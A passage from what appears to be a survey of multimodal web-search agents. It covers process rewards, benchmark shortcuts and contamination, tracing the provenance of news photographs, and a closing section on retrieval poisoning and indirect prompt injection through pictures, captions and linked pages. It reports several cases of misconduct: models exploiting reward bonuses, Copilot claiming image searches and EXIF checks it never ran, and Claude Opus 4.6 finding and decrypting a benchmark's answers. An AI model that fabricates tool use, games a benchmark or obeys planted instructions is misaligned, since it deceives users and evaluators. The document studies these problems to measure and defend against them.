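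Removing the thumbnails at test time lowered accuracy from 69.8% to 66.1%, a net loss of 19 correct answers out of 471 questions. The agent had trained with thumbnails, so part of the loss may come from the unfamiliar format. The rest of the improvement from the rewritten examples probably has other causes, such as clearer reasoning by a stronger model.

Comparing thumbnails helps an agent reject look-alikes but does little to prevent errors in later steps. For instance, it would not have prevented the mistake about Dan Reeder's songs, because the agent had already identified him correctly.

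An agent also can't check a match unless it still has access to the picture. Many systems give the model only text about the pictures they find. Liu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter agent that keeps every retrieved picture in its trajectory, then tested it with those pictures removed from later turns. Its average over eight tests fell from 56.0% to 46.9%, and its score on MMSearch-Plus fell from 37.8% to 23.3%.

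Their own test, VisTarget-Bench, measures several of the steps separately. It has 150 questions whose answers are visible only in a particular picture that the agent must find, and the agent has to cite the picture it relied on. The trained agent cited a picture in 20.7% of its responses. Of those responses, 87.1% cited the right picture, and of the responses with the right picture, 77.8% gave the right answer. Multiplying the three rates shows that about 14% of all responses cited the right picture and answered correctly. The agent's overall accuracy was 30.2%, so more than half of its correct answers did not cite the picture that contained the answer. The agent may have seen the picture in many of these cases without citing it, but a user could not easily check.

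### Rewarding the steps as well as the answer

As with crops, an agent rewarded only for its final answer gets the same reward for a lucky guess as for a careful check. Several groups have therefore tried process-based rewards, which also give credit for good intermediate steps.

Sathish and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter agent to mark each search result as useful or not before continuing. During training, GPT-5 judged the same results with access to the correct answer, and the agent received a bonus for agreeing with GPT-5. The agent received this bonus only if its final answer was also correct, because the researchers had found that models exploited bonuses that did not depend on the answer. After training, the agent marked the results on its own.

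A retrained version of MMSearch-R1 scored 56.4% on FVQA, a set of factual questions about pictures. Adding a reward that discouraged needless searches raised the score to 59.9%, and the version that also judged its own results reached 64.2%. When a good query had returned something useful, the agent still went wrong 29.1% of the time, down from 33.8%.

The agent was much better at keeping useful results than at rejecting useless ones. It rejected only 82 of the 2,933 results that GPT-5 considered useful, but it accepted 1,495 of the 2,557 that GPT-5 considered noise, or 58%. Such an agent will often continue with a page about something other than what it needs.

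Zhao, Hao and colleagues trained a small model to score how well an answer uses its sources. The score, from 1 to 7, depends on how many checks the answer passes in order, including whether it cites a relevant page, whether its sources are independent and whether it deals with conflicts between them. They then trained Qwen3-8B to write answers from fixed sets of search results, with this score as the only reward. On 512 questions, its average score from a separate judge rose from 2.83 to 4.19.

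Much of that improvement came from learning to cite relevant pages at all. The number of answers with the lowest score, given when a main claim has no relevant citation, fell from 186 to 20. The number that passed every check rose from 25 to 50, still under a tenth of the total. The score measures how an answer uses its sources, not whether the answer is true, so these results don't show that the model became more accurate.

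*ProMMSearchAgent* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rewarded the model for deciding correctly whether to search. Much like MMSearch-R1, it first labelled each question by whether it needed a search. A question needed one if the model failed it eight times without tools. During training, 70% of the reward depended on the final answer, 20% on whether the model's choice to search or not matched the label, and 10% on format.

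The resulting agent beat MMSearch-R1 by 5.1 points on FVQA, 6.3 on InfoSeek and 11.3 on MMSearch. But the researchers trained other versions with different rewards, and the results suggest that the reward for the search decision contributed little to accuracy. The table shows each version's average result over five tests, in per cent.

| Reward for the decision to search | Accuracy | Questions on which the agent used a tool |
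|---|---|---|
| Credit for agreeing with the label (20% of reward) | 52.8 | 88.8 |
| The same credit at 30% of reward | 49.5 | 89.1 |
| No credit | 52.6 | 99.8 |
| Credit for any tool call | 48.8 | 99.6 |
| Penalty for any tool call, as in MMSearch-R1 | 47.7 | 81.9 |

With no credit for the decision, the agent searched on almost every question and was about as accurate on average as it was with the credit. On MMSearch it was more accurate without the credit, at 58.5% against 55.2%. The credit mainly reduced the number of searches, and it lowered accuracy less than the penalty, which discourages searches even when the agent needs them.

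Yan and colleagues describe the method as robust to moderate changes in the weights, but raising the weight from 20% to 30% lowered average accuracy by 3.3 points. Either the method is sensitive to this setting or repeated training runs vary by several points, in which case small differences between the versions mean little. The reward also covers only the decision to search, so an agent earns the same credit for searching whether it then compares the match with the user's picture or accepts the first title it sees.

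## How far can the benchmark scores be trusted?

A benchmark score should show how well an agent looks at a picture and finds things out about it. But an agent can reach the right answer in other ways, and its score can change even when the agent stays the same. Tests of visual search have four main problems:

- The wording of the question gives the answer away. *VistaHop* criticises a question from an older test that asks when in April 2025 visitors could tour Coast Guard and Navy ships "in this area". It comes with a picture, but someone who never sees the picture can work out the dates from the text.
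- The model learned the answer in training and has no need to search.
- The search engine returns the page or picture that the question's author started from, so a difficult search becomes a lookup.
- The web changes between runs. Pages vanish and rankings shift, so the same agent sees different results a month later.

The last problem can raise or lower a score. The others usually raise it.

### The Vision-DeepResearch Benchmark

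Zeng, Huang and colleagues, in *Vision-DeepResearch Benchmark* (February 2026), looked for shortcuts in five existing tests. They ran each model with and without whole-image search and text search, then replaced the picture with a written description. This table gives Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy in per cent on three of those tests and on VDR-Bench, the test they built in response.

| What the model had | LiveVQA | FVQA | MMSearch | VDR-Bench |
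|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 60.3 | 60.7 | 39.8 | 8.2 |
| Picture, whole-image search | 64.3 | 66.7 | 50.3 | 9.8 |
| Picture, text search | 72.7 | 69.3 | 57.3 | 5.4 |
| Picture, both searches | 76.3 | 75.7 | 69.6 | 10.6 |
| Description only | 46.3 | 37.3 | 28.1 | 4.6 |
| Description, text search | 56.0 | 43.0 | 33.3 | 5.2 |

The model answered about 60% of the LiveVQA and FVQA questions with no search at all, so a high score on either test is weak evidence of search ability. Searching once with the whole image raised scores by up to 10.5 points on the older tests, and by 19.0 points on FVQA for the smaller Qwen3-VL-30B. Zeng and colleagues attribute such gains to near-identical copies of the images on the web, whose titles identify the subject.

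Text search helped Gemini 2.5 Pro more than whole-image search did on all three older tests. Zeng and colleagues take this as a sign that the questions leak their answers, but the model still had the picture. It could have recognised a building and then searched for its name, which is a legitimate use of the picture. The rows with descriptions are better evidence, though a description can also name the building. The experiment shows that many of these questions don't need reverse image search, but it is less clear how many could be answered without the picture.

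For VDR-Bench, annotators cropped objects, logos and people by hand from pictures that show several things, then searched with each crop. A model and then human reviewers checked the names the searches returned, and the reviewers rejected names that a whole-image search would easily reveal. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a simple question about each remaining subject. The researchers then extended the questions using a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, so that a question about a logo might become one about the city where the company has its headquarters. Finally, reviewers removed questions that could be answered from text or general knowledge. The finished test has 2,000 questions.

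Without search, the five general-purpose models tested scored between 3.8% and 9.5% on VDR-Bench. Region search and text search raised this to between 13.2% and 21.2%, with the open model Qwen3-VL-235B ahead of both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. Prompting the models to crop at several scales and keep refining their searches then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 16.2% to 30.0% and GPT-5 from 19.2% to 26.6%. Zeng and colleagues describe the problem as "lazy search", meaning that models with extensive built-in knowledge tend to rely on it and underuse their tools. A low score can therefore reflect a tendency to search too little as well as an inability to search.

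Like *AGENTVISTA*, VDR-Bench leaves out the cases where an exact match would be most useful, so its scores don't measure how often whole-image search works on ordinary pictures.

### Controls and what they rule out

Researchers have several ways to check where correct answers come from:

| Control | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | The wording or the model's memory is enough | The picture leads straight to the question's source page |
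| Description in place of the picture | A few words about the picture are enough | A fuller description might have been enough |
| Blank image | The agent can succeed with its usual tools but no picture | The picture leads straight to the question's source page |
| Fixed knowledge base | The web changed, or the agent found the test's answers online | The model already knew the answer |
| Cached search results | The search results differed between runs | The cached results contain leaked answers |

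The question-only check is strictest when the model can search the web. *RACE* (2026), a paper on training multimodal search agents, ran this version after simpler checks had removed questions that named their subject. Of the candidate questions, 2.4% failed but passed after rewriting, and 2.7% still failed after a second revision, so the researchers discarded them.

A question can also need only one of its two pictures. On 499 questions written to need both, the agent in *RACE* scored 40.9% with both pictures and an average of 8.2% with only one. *VistaHop* applies a similar check within a single picture by masking the object that a clue refers to and measuring how much the model's probability for the correct answer falls. If it falls only slightly, a reviewer examines the question.

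Results based on written descriptions are harder to interpret because they depend on which person or model wrote the descriptions. In VC-VQA, for example, a small model described the pictures.

In their study of silent failures, Wu, Gao and Yang took 208 runs on MMSearch-Plus that had ended in a correct answer, replaced each picture with a white rectangle of the same size, and ran the agents again. In 206 cases, the agent no longer answered correctly. In the other two, the question's text contained enough information to answer it.

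Agents' results vary between runs, so some of the 206 would probably have failed on a second attempt even with the picture. The researchers don't report that comparison. But even if half would have failed anyway, about 100 correct answers should have remained, so the pictures were clearly necessary. The result doesn't show how the agents used them. An agent that had found the source page through reverse image search would also fail this test, because a white rectangle gives the search nothing to match.

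### Questions the model can already answer

The clearest measurements of prior knowledge come from text-only tests. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions. MiniMax M2.5, with no tools, answered 44.5% of the questions correctly at least once in four attempts.

The researchers then gave the models a tool to search a fixed collection of documents, from which they had removed everything that supported the correct answers. MiniMax M2.5's score fell to 8.0%, and the average score of six models fell from 26.1% without tools to 6.2%. The models evidently abandoned many correct guesses when the search failed to confirm them. Abandoning an unconfirmed guess can be sensible, but the drop suggests that much of the models' success with tools comes from confirming answers they had already guessed.

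To remove this advantage, the researchers wrote 335 questions that depend on little-known facts from the previous 90 days. Every model scored below 2% without tools. With search, scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, and the ranking of the models changed. People needed about as much effort on the new questions as on BrowseComp's, so greater difficulty probably doesn't explain the drop.

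### Agents that find the answers online

An agent can also find a benchmark's answers while taking the test. Researchers call this search-time contamination. If a share c of the questions have answers that the agent finds, and it scores a on those questions but would have scored b without the leak, then:

inflation = c × (a − b)

Han, Mankikar and colleagues checked the logs of three Perplexity search agents in *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025). On about 3.4% of the expert-level questions in Humanity's Last Exam, the agents found a copy of the test on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. Blocking the site cut accuracy by about 15% on the affected questions across three benchmarks. If that means 15 percentage points, the leak inflated the overall score by only about half a point (0.034 × 15). But blocking one site doesn't remove copies elsewhere, and scores also fell when the researchers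 excluded pages published after the test came out.

Older tests leak more answers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, found that an agent from Alibaba retrieved the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, a collection of medical exam questions. It scored about 97% on those questions and between 84% and 90% on questions without an answer leak. By the formula, the leaks inflate its overall score by roughly 2 to 3 points, assuming the leaked questions are no easier than the others. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions sampled from another medical test.

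Developers have found the same problem in their own results. Anthropic lowered Claude Opus 4.6's multi-agent BrowseComp score from 86.81% to 86.57% after an improved check flagged 11 unintended solutions. With the leaks removed, the model still answered 8 of the 11 correctly. Anthropic also lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score, from 82.62% to 82.07%, and that model still answered 5 of 11 correctly. The Decoder reported that in one case Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking, found the encrypted answers and decrypted them. Across 40 hacking exercises, NIST, the US standards agency, counted three cases in which GPT-5 used a solution it had found online and one in which o3 did.

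These corrections are small, but they can matter when leading models are less than a point apart. None of the counts include leaks through reverse image search, which could be more or less common. If a public dataset shows a question beside its picture, an image search engine can match that picture exactly.

*Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) describes a more direct check. The researchers give the agent either the correct value or a matching wrong one during a run, and test whether it scores higher with the correct value.

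### When the web changes between runs

*ModalSearcher* reports five repeated runs of three agents on four tests, as well as five gradings of one fixed set of answers by a model. Accuracy generally varied more between runs than between gradings, so changing the grading model would not remove most of the variation. The differences between runs come from both the search results and the agent's own randomness.

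A fixed collection of documents solves the first of these problems. *InterLV-Search* (2026) uses a local index for its two easier levels and the live web for the hardest, which separates controlled comparisons from realistic ones. Yan and colleagues instead stored the Google Lens results for each question's picture, so every call returns the same top three matches. This works for whole-image searches, but region searches would require storing results for every box an agent might draw.

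For tests that have to use the live web, *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) recommends running all the agents within a short period and publishing the raw search results. Even then, scores from a small test have a wide margin of error. *VisSearch-Bench* (Wu, Nie and colleagues, November 2026) reports that the best of 16 models fully solved 26.47% of 204 visual search tasks. If the tasks are treated as a random sample, the 95% margin of error is about 6 points either way, so a model that scored 23% might be just as good.

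### Who took the picture?

Geolocation means using what a picture shows to work out where it was taken, and many specialised methods train on or search through a reference collection of photographs with known locations. *Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) audited five geolocation tests. In four of them, between 56% and 98% of the test pictures came from people who also had pictures in the reference collection. One person's photographs often share a camera, a style and a region, so a method can score well by matching the photographer rather than the place.

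The researchers rebuilt the collection for OpenStreetView-5M, a test that uses street-level photographs, so that no photographer's work appeared in both the training and test sets. The table shows the percentage of the time that each of five of the 11 methods named the right country, with its rank in brackets.

| Method | Usual collection | Photographers separated |
|---|---|---|
| PLONK | 73.6 (1) | 46.9 (4) |
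| GeoRanker | 70.8 (2) | 47.8 (3) |
| Nearest-neighbour retrieval | 70.7 (3) | 42.4 (6) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66.4 (4) | 66.4 (1) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 57.9 (6) | 57.9 (2) |

Gemini and GPT don't use the collection, so their scores stay the same. The new collection is smaller, but that doesn't explain the other methods' losses. When the researchers removed the same number of pictures at random, accuracy changed by at most 1.2 points for the three methods they tested on a larger sample. Separating photographers also left some areas with no reference pictures, but PLONK still lost 24.8 points on test pictures from areas that had them.

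A second test, YFCC4k, shows the effect without any change to the collection. The share of pictures that GeoRanker located to within a kilometre was 6.4 points higher than Gemini 3.8 Flash's when the photographer was in GeoRanker's database, and 9.5 points lower when the photographer was not.

The specialised methods' lead clearly depended on familiar photographers. Leakage may have affected the general models' scores, because both tests use public photographs that could have been in those models' training data.

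### Scoring each step

A control that tests whether a question needs its picture can't show where a particular run went wrong, so *Agentic-MME* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, April 2026) scores the steps as well as the answer. Its 418 tasks have more than 2,000 checkpoints, and annotators spent an average of more than ten hours on each task. For each step that changes the picture, they recorded its purpose, the right tool, a correct resulting image, and a question that should be answerable from that image, such as what a road is called. For each search, they recorded suitable keywords, useful pages and the fact that the agent should find.

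The search score is the share of search checkpoints at which the results contain the expected fact. One image score measures whether the agent used an image tool at the right step, and another measures whether any resulting image contains the evidence.

Similar final scores can hide large differences in how a model handles images. GPT-5.2 answered 31.2% of questions correctly when it had to write code to edit pictures, and 35.0% when it had ready-made tools. But it seldom wrote any image-processing code in the first setting, and its overall score on the visual checkpoints was 10.4%, compared with 58.1% with the ready-made tools.

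On the hardest tasks, with ready-made tools, a model with good crops could still score badly:

| Model | Correct answers (%) | Used an image tool when needed (%) | Obtained the right evidence (%) | Search checkpoints passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.3 | 87.5 | 28.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 10.1 | 48.8 | 48.4 | 8.1 |

Gemini 3 Pro often called a tool and got back an image that didn't contain the evidence it needed. Qwen3-VL-235B obtained the right evidence more often but answered far fewer questions, which its search score may partly explain. Accuracy alone would not show that the two models need different improvements.

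Across the models, reluctance to use the tools accounted for up to about half of the errors. Other runs failed because the agent cropped irrelevant regions or kept repeating tool calls. Wei and colleagues measure the excess against a human's run:

overthinking = max(0, agent's calls − human's calls) / (human's calls + 1)

If a person needs two calls and the agent makes eight, the result is 6/3, or 2. When it wrote code, GPT-5-mini averaged about 12 calls per task, compared with about 2 for people, and answered only 33.5% correctly.

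Checkpoint scores can also be misleading. A visual checkpoint passes if any image contains the evidence, even if the model ignores that evidence, as DeepEyes did with its crops. An agent that already knows a fact can skip the search and lose a checkpoint despite being right. The tasks also need tools less often than their design suggests. Annotators built them around details that a strong model had missed, yet Gemini 3 Flash answered 39.8% of them correctly with no tools and 52.2% with all tools. With every image removed, it scored 2.6%.

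Wei and colleagues also used the annotations to help the models. Giving Gemini 3 Flash the correct crops raised its accuracy from 52.2% to 58.4%. Adding a description of each step, with the answers masked, raised it to 76.2%, so this model gained more from being told what to do next than from seeing the right part of the picture.

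## Can these agents tell where a news photograph came from?

A photograph's provenance is who took it, where and when, and where it first appeared. Fact-checkers need to know this because false news stories often use real photographs of something else. Reverse image search should be good at finding provenance, since press agencies sell their pictures to many outlets and each outlet that runs one puts another copy online.

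### How a fact-checker traces a photograph

A news photograph's file may show where it came from, because cameras and phones can store the date, and sometimes the coordinates, as EXIF data. Many social networks remove this data, but Hunter (2026) warns in *No Exact Matches Found*, an article from the training company OSINT Combine, that a fascination with AI can lead people to skip checking for it.

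The next step is to look for exact matches in several engines. Bellingcat's *Search by Image*, a page in the investigative group's toolkit, describes a browser extension that can send a picture to every engine it supports at once. The fact-checker then looks for the oldest copy. In an example from MCSI's *Performing Reverse Image Searches* (2022), TinEye searched 55.3 billion images and found 30 results, mostly from the BBC, and a filter could bring up the oldest. The dates must fall in this order:

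date taken ≤ date first published ≤ date of the oldest copy found

If someone shares a picture as a photograph of this week's flood and a reverse image search finds a copy from 2021, the claim is false. But if the oldest copy found is from this week, the picture could still be years old, because the search engine may have missed an earlier one. So the fact-checker also opens the matching pages, follows the photo credit back to the agency, and compares the caption with what the picture shows.

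Columbia Journalism Review gives the example of a photograph that Alberto Saiz took for the Associated Press on 30 October 2024, showing people walking through flooded streets in Valencia, Spain. Google's reverse image search returns news articles that ran it, many with a clear credit.

Searching with a description of the picture works much less well. A news caption mostly contains facts that aren't visible in the picture, such as the name of the town, the date and the photographer, so the searcher can't include them in the description. The same words can also fit many pictures, as with the whitewashed chapel. ChatGPT's o4-mini-high identified a photograph of a house in Morocco after the 2023 earthquake as one of a Ukrainian city under shelling. Both scenes could be described as a kitchen with a partly collapsed ceiling.

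### The Tow Center test

In 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether seven chatbots could identify the origins of news photographs: Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and two versions of ChatGPT, o4-mini-high and GPT-5 Thinking. The researchers gave them ten pictures by photojournalists from prominent agencies and asked whether each was real, where and when it was taken, and what its source was. Of 280 queries, 14 (5%) produced a fully correct answer, which had to give the right location, date and photographer.

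GPT-5 did best, answering just over a quarter of its queries correctly. If each chatbot received 40 queries, GPT-5 gave about 11 of the 14 correct answers and the other six chatbots together gave about three. GPT-5 also appeared to run a reverse image search sometimes, and it correctly gave addresses of pages that carried the picture. The others seemed to work from descriptions.

Perplexity identified the Valencia photograph this way. It noticed a Spanish-looking number plate, southern European buildings and muddy brown water, worked out which flood this was, and then searched for photographers who had covered it. This was the only one of the ten pictures Perplexity got right. Grok noticed many of the same clues but gave too much weight to a shirt that read "Venice Beach" and placed the flood in Venice, Italy.

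When a chatbot got the location wrong, it often got the date and photographer wrong too. The chatbots were most accurate on location and least accurate on the photographer, as we would expect if each answer depends on the one before. Most mistook Pope Leo, photographed in the month of his election, for one of his predecessors, which led them to the wrong date.

Every chatbot called at least one of the real photographs AI-generated, and o4-mini-high did so for six. GPT-5 rejected a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza, saying that "a thorough reverse search" had not found it in reputable outlets or photo agencies. News organisations had published all ten pictures widely.

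Copilot did worse with a photograph of the Myanmar earthquake. It said it had extracted EXIF data, searched Google Lens, TinEye and Yandex, and checked US copyright records, and it concluded that John Smith had taken the picture at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow. The uploaded screenshot contained no EXIF data, and Copilot had made up the searches and the copyright check too. This is an extreme form of the provenance hallucination described earlier.

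Ten photographs are a small sample. The test also can't show how well the chatbots catch fakes, because all ten were real and a chatbot that called every picture real would have made no mistakes about whether the pictures were real.

### Newer models

Much stronger models have since replaced these, and we don't know how the models of December 2026 would do on the same ten pictures. News reports from 2026 show that chatbots were still making similar mistakes. In February, US strikes hit a school in Minab, Iran, and Iran's foreign minister later posted a photograph of rows of small graves. Some opposition accounts called the picture AI-generated, but verification work then confirmed that it was authentic (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). According to an article on longform.social, Gemini attributed a photograph of the burials to the 2023 earthquake in Turkey, while Grok called it a stock photo of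 Covid burials in Jakarta in 2021.

The chatbots don't all fail on the same pictures. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Grok repeatedly called an altered photograph of a White House state dinner authentic, while ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it and Copilot found the evidence insufficient. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported in August that several models gave it misinformation about fake content, both before and after it published its corrections.

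Such cases show that errors persist but not how common they are. The best recent evidence on frequency comes from *EviScene* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested newer models on 1,527 images in October. The model receives an image with no caption and has to decide whether the situation shown is factually supported. Some AI-generated images show true situations, so detecting AI generation isn't enough. The researchers compared models that saw only the image with the same models working as agents, which could inspect details, search the web, run reverse image searches and compare pictures. They blocked fact-checking sites so that the agents couldn't look up a published verdict.

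They measured balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (share of true images accepted + share of false images rejected) / 2

A model that accepts everything scores 50%. A stricter measure counts an answer only if the verdict is right and the explanation gives sufficient evidence for it. The table shows both scores as percentages.

| Model | Balanced accuracy, image only | Balanced accuracy, with tools | Right with sufficient evidence, image only | Right with sufficient evidence, with tools |
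|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9 | 78.1 | 3.7 | 50.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 75.6 | 81.6 | 9.1 | 42.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.6 | 62.4 | 5.6 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.7 | 72.3 | 1.7 | 42.9 |

The tools changed the explanations far more than the verdicts. GPT-5.5 was right about three quarters of the time with or without tools, but the share of its correct verdicts that came with sufficient evidence rose from about one in 20 without tools to about two thirds with them. A fact-checker can use a verdict that comes with sufficient evidence, because someone else can check it. Gemini 3.7 Flash graded all the answers, including its own, so small differences between models mean little.

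Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same weakness as the chatbots in the Tow Center test. It accepted only 29% of the true images without tools and 30% with them. GPT-5.5 accepted 84% with tools, so not all newer models reject true images this often.

Wang and colleagues also trained the small Qwen model for this task, which raised its score for correct verdicts with sufficient evidence to 52.3%. Without image retrieval, which seems to include both reverse image search and image search by words, the score fell to 40.0%. Removing web search lowered it further, to 35.9%. However, the test measures whether an agent can tell if a scene is true, so an agent can do well without finding out who took the photograph.

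### When there is no copy to find

Reverse image search can't trace a photograph that someone took ten minutes ago and posted once. An investigator then has to rely on what is visible in the photograph, and a chatbot can be more useful for that than a search engine.

In June 2025, Bellingcat gave 25 of its own travel photographs to 20 models and used Google Lens as a control. According to The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025), a few ChatGPT models beat Lens slightly, and the rest did worse. Those few models were o3, o4-mini and o4-mini-high, the last of which did poorly in the Tow Center test.

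The two results are compatible. Bellingcat's pictures were private holiday snaps, so Lens probably had no exact match to find and could offer only visual matches. The Tow Center used pictures with many copies online, where an exact match leads directly to the photo credit. Geolocation is also a smaller task than establishing provenance, because a model can name the square where a protest took place without determining whether it happened yesterday or five years ago.

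Bellingcat repeated its test two months later with 24 models and 20 of the pictures, scoring each answer from 0 to 10. Google's AI Mode did best, according to *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, the Global Investigative Journalism Network's republication of the results. It was the only model to correctly locate a photograph of a beach hotel and a Ferris wheel in Noordwijk, in the Netherlands. Several older models had chosen Scheveningen, a Dutch resort that also has a Ferris wheel, and GPT-5 Pro chose France. GPT-5 did considerably worse overall than the older o4-mini-high. Most models gave at least one confident wrong answer.

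Models can also identify details that people miss. In the Tow Center test, most of them read the out-of-focus signs in a photograph of a Los Angeles protest, which helped them find the exact location. Foeke Postma, who ran Bellingcat's tests, told Columbia Journalism Review that the models sometimes pick out features that Postma might not recognise immediately. Investigators can then check the model's suggestion against maps and other photographs. The same ability makes it easier to work out where private photographs were taken, which a later section covers.

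The date is harder to recover from visual clues than the location. In *NewsRECON*, Tonglet, Gurevych and colleagues (2026) studied news photographs for which reverse image search doesn't help, which they describe as a common situation. They tested small open models on pictures from *The New York Times*. Given only the picture, Qwen2.5VL-7B named the exact location in 32.5% of cases and the exact date in 3.2%.

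Tonglet and colleagues then searched a collection of up to 88,859 news articles for articles about the same place or event as each test picture, after removing any that contained the test pictures. Giving the model the top three articles raised its scores to 35.5% for location and 4.8% for date. The newer Qwen3.5-9B gained more on location, rising from 26.7% to 34.8%, but still dated only 4.1% of the pictures correctly. Larger models would probably do better, but a photograph of a street often contains nothing that shows the date it was taken.

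Chatbots also don't always beat Lens on pictures that have no copies online. In February 2026, Russell tried several tools on new photographs of Yale University (*Be careful about using image search*, 2026). Lens correctly identified a college dining hall that Gemini placed in Toronto and Bing placed at Emory University. The trial was informal and used a few pictures of buildings, a subject on which reverse image search had helped a lot in the 2024 experiments.

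### When the search results repeat a rumour

An agent can run the right search and still get a false description of the image. For *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025), the charity Full Fact used Lens to search for stills from misleading videos it had already fact-checked. The AI overview, a generated summary that sometimes appears above the results, failed to recognise fake footage or made false claims for at least ten of the videos.

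In four cases the overview repeated the false claim that had spread with the video. One video seems to show a crowd on a beach in Goa, India, but people had shared it as asylum seekers arriving in Dover. The overview described a crowd "gathered on Dover Beach". Another overview identified a plane leaving Heathrow in 2024 as the Air India flight that crashed in Ahmedabad in June 2025.

Google told Full Fact that the fault lay in the visual search results, where web pages and social media posts paired the matching picture with false information. The same pages could mislead agents, because an agent that calls Lens directly avoids the overview but still receives titles from many of them. Copied captions are not independent evidence, so the agent should look for the oldest copy or the original credit instead of counting matches.

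Other errors seem to come from the summary itself. Two frames taken moments apart in a clip from the video game Arma 3 produced different overviews, one describing an air defence system and the other a SpaceX rocket launch. Repeating the same search could also change the answer. The Independent reported that an overview had linked a stabbing attack on a train near Huntingdon, England, to a video that was almost certainly AI-generated.

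A more recent test suggests the same weakness. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and were better than search engines at not passing them on. AI summaries above search results did worse. The questions were about false stories rather than the origin of photographs, so the result may not apply to photographs. But people who search with pictures now see these summaries more often. *Google Images Results With Lens To AI Mode* (Schwartz, November 2026) describes a Lens button in Google's image results that leads to a follow-up question in an AI overview or AI Mode.

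### What "no match" means

In September 2026 Hunter searched with a photograph taken at known coordinates in Donetsk, in eastern Ukraine. Google Lens found no exact matches and suggested that the picture might be unique or not yet widely shared. AI Mode confidently named the wrong place. Yandex found the same picture in three sizes on several websites.

"No match" means that one engine, searching one index in one mode, returned nothing at that moment, so it doesn't show that a picture is unique. The engine may never have visited the page the picture is on, or may have dropped that page since. A crop or an edit may also have changed the picture too much for the engine to match it. An engine can't return a picture that isn't in its index, which is one reason investigators build their own engines. *The Indicator Guide to building your own reverse image search engine* (Jhaveri, 2026) explains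 how to do this for a private collection.

A failed search can still count as evidence. Let a be the probability of finding no copy on a news site if the picture is fake, and b the probability if it is real. Then:

odds of a fake after the search = odds before × a / b

Suppose the picture is initially as likely to be fake as genuine, and a is 0.95. If it is a bystander's snapshot of a back street, news sites may well have ignored it, so b might be 0.8. The chance that it is fake then rises only from 50% to 54%. If the picture instead shows heads of state posing together at a summit, b might be 0.05, and the chance rises to 95%.

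Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) covers a case like the second one. The Russian embassy in South Africa had posted a selfie of Vladimir Putin with other leaders at a September BRICS summit. Lead Stories found no credible news organisation using the picture, but it also relied on three AI detectors, all of which classified the picture as AI-generated.

GPT-5's response about the Gaza photograph used much the same argument, that such a striking scene would probably have appeared in the press. The argument was reasonable, but it relied on the assumption that a search would have found any published copy. The value of b has to include the chance that the search misses a copy. If the agent never ran a search, a and b are equal and the odds don't change.

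### What an agent should record

A finding about provenance is useful to other people only if they can check it. An agent that reports "a reverse image search found no earlier copies" should record enough for someone else to repeat the search:

| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| The engine and the mode | Lens and AI Mode can give different answers for the same picture |
| The date, and the country searched from | Indexes and results change, and engines may vary them by country |
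| The file, and the coordinates of any crop | A crop is a different query from the whole picture |
| The addresses of the matched page and the matched image | A reader can compare the pictures and read the caption |
| The page's date, and whether the match is exact or visual | An older page can disprove a claim only if it shows the same picture |
| Searches that returned nothing | They show where the agent has already looked |

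*AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (2026) describes a fact-checking system that gives its model the title, page date, page address and image address of each Lens match, and notes which of the user's pictures the match relates to. The listing doesn't label matches as exact or visual, and the prompt describes them all as pages with a similar picture.

The software that runs the tools should write this record, because a model can invent one, as Copilot did. With a log of the actual calls, a user could have seen that Copilot never searched TinEye. Someone still has to open the pages to check whether the model read the results correctly. An analyst quoted by PolitiFact (2026) likewise advises checking the sources chatbots provide and never relying only on their summaries.

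## How can an attacker tamper with what the tools return?

An attacker can plant false material for an agent to find, which researchers call retrieval poisoning. The agent can then give a false answer even if it logs every search and opens every matching page. An attacker can also hide instructions in a picture or page, hoping that the agent will follow them as though its user had written them. This is called indirect prompt injection, and its effects can go beyond false answers. For example, an agent with access to someone's email might forward private messages to a stranger.

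### Where an attacker can get in

Suppose an attacker wants to mislead or take over agents that people ask about the roadside chapel. This table shows five points of entry.

| Point of entry | What the attacker must control | What the agent might do wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| The user's picture | A picture that the user saves and uploads | Obey text in the picture as though the user had typed it |
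| The resized copy | Such a picture, adapted to the way the software shrinks it | Read text that the user never saw |
| The matched image | A picture that the search engine indexes and ranks highly | Treat an altered detail, such as an extra window, as fact |
| The caption or other metadata | Words stored with a picture, which may be someone else's | Attach a false name, place or date to the chapel |
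| The linked page | A page that the engine returns with a match | Repeat a false claim, or follow an instruction to open another address |

To tamper with the user's picture, an attacker has to get an altered version to the user. They can tamper with the matched image, its caption or the linked page without contacting the user, so one planted item could affect everyone who asks about the chapel. Cropping adds another risk because it enlarges part of a picture, and writing too small for a person to notice may become legible to the agent.

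Captions are often the easiest thing for an attacker to change. *Hidden in the Metadata* (Edemacu and Shokri, 2026) gives the examples of product listings, news archives and scientific image collections, where the owners may control the pictures but let many people write the descriptions.

### What makes poisoning work

A planted item changes an answer only if the search returns it and the agent then relies on it:

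probability of success = r × c

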